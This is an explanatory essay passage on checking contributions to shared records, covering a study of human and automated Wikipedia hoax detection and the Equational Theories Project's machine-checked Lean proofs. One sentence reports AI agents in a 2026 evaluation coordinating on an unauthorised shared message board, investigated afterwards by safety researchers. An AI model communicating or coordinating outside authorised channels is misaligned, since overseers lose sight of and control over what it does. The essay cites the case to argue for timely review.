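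Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people could spot a hoax from its text. They showed raters pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and did not let them search the web or follow links. The raters chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust well-formatted articles. A computer program got 86% of the same pairs right, partly because it also used the article creator's earlier edits and the number of other articles that mentioned the subject. A reviewer on the bridge would similarly do better to follow the links behind the steel grade than to judge whether the entry reads well.

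Wikipedia's true record is probably worse than these figures. The study could include only hoaxes that someone eventually found. It also left out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no standard way to label them. An example of such a mistake would be a wrong grade of steel in a long, mostly correct report on a bridge.

If nobody is assigned to check entries as they arrive, the record may only help to explain an accident after it has happened. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, studied the agents' behaviour only afterwards, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

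### Proofs that a program can check

The most reliable way to check every entry is to have a program do it. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematical collaboration that worked this way. Terence Tao, one of the leaders of Polymath, launched the project in September 2024, and more than fifty people contributed.

The project's participants studied laws about operations that, like addition, combine two things to get a third. If ◇ stands for the operation, one law is that order makes no difference: *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. Another is that grouping makes no difference: *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*) = (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z*. They took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. There were 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 such questions.

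One operation that obeys the law about grouping but breaks the law about order is enough to show that the first law does not imply the second. For example, let *x* ◇ *y* always equal *x*. Grouping then makes no difference, because the result is always the leftmost item. But order matters, because 1 ◇ 2 = 1 and 2 ◇ 1 = 2.

Polymath had relied on people to review and combine contributions, which could not work for 22 million statements. The contributors also came from many backgrounds, and most did not know each other well enough to take a proof on trust. So the project required formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Contributors discussed ideas in a public chat forum and claimed tasks on GitHub, where software made sure only one person held each task. When someone submitted a proof, Lean checked it automatically and a person reviewed it before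 it joined the shared repository.

By 14 April 2025 the project had determined whether each implication was true, and about 37% were. Many of the informal proofs that people and programs produced had contained significant errors, but Lean let the group combine this work into a reliable whole. Contributors could also work on small parts of the problem without understanding what the others had done.

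Reviewers could check a proof without knowing what its author had read, as with Polymath's final paper. This read set matters when readers have to trust the author's judgement, which a formal proof doesn't require.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. If somebody typed a law incorrectly, Lean would accept a valid proof about the wrong law. Bolan and colleagues stress that only human review can catch such mistakes, in definitions as well as statements. A team of maintainers did this review, and the paper advises later projects to set up such a team before they begin, because too few reviewers at the start can lead to poor decisions that are hard to undo.

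Reviewers also had to trust some of the programs around Lean. Checking all 22 million answers separately would have taken too long, so the group proved 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications in Lean and used other software to work out the rest. For instance, if law A implies law B and law B implies law C, the software could conclude that A implies C. Lean did not verify that software or the scripts that ran the automatic checks.

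If the ninth worker wrote its load calculation in a form that a program can check, a reviewer could accept the arithmetic without knowing what the worker had read. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the 1961 repair was the right one to use, whether the safety margin was reasonable and whether the formula suited a bridge of that age. A short, enforced list of inputs would save the most work on those decisions.
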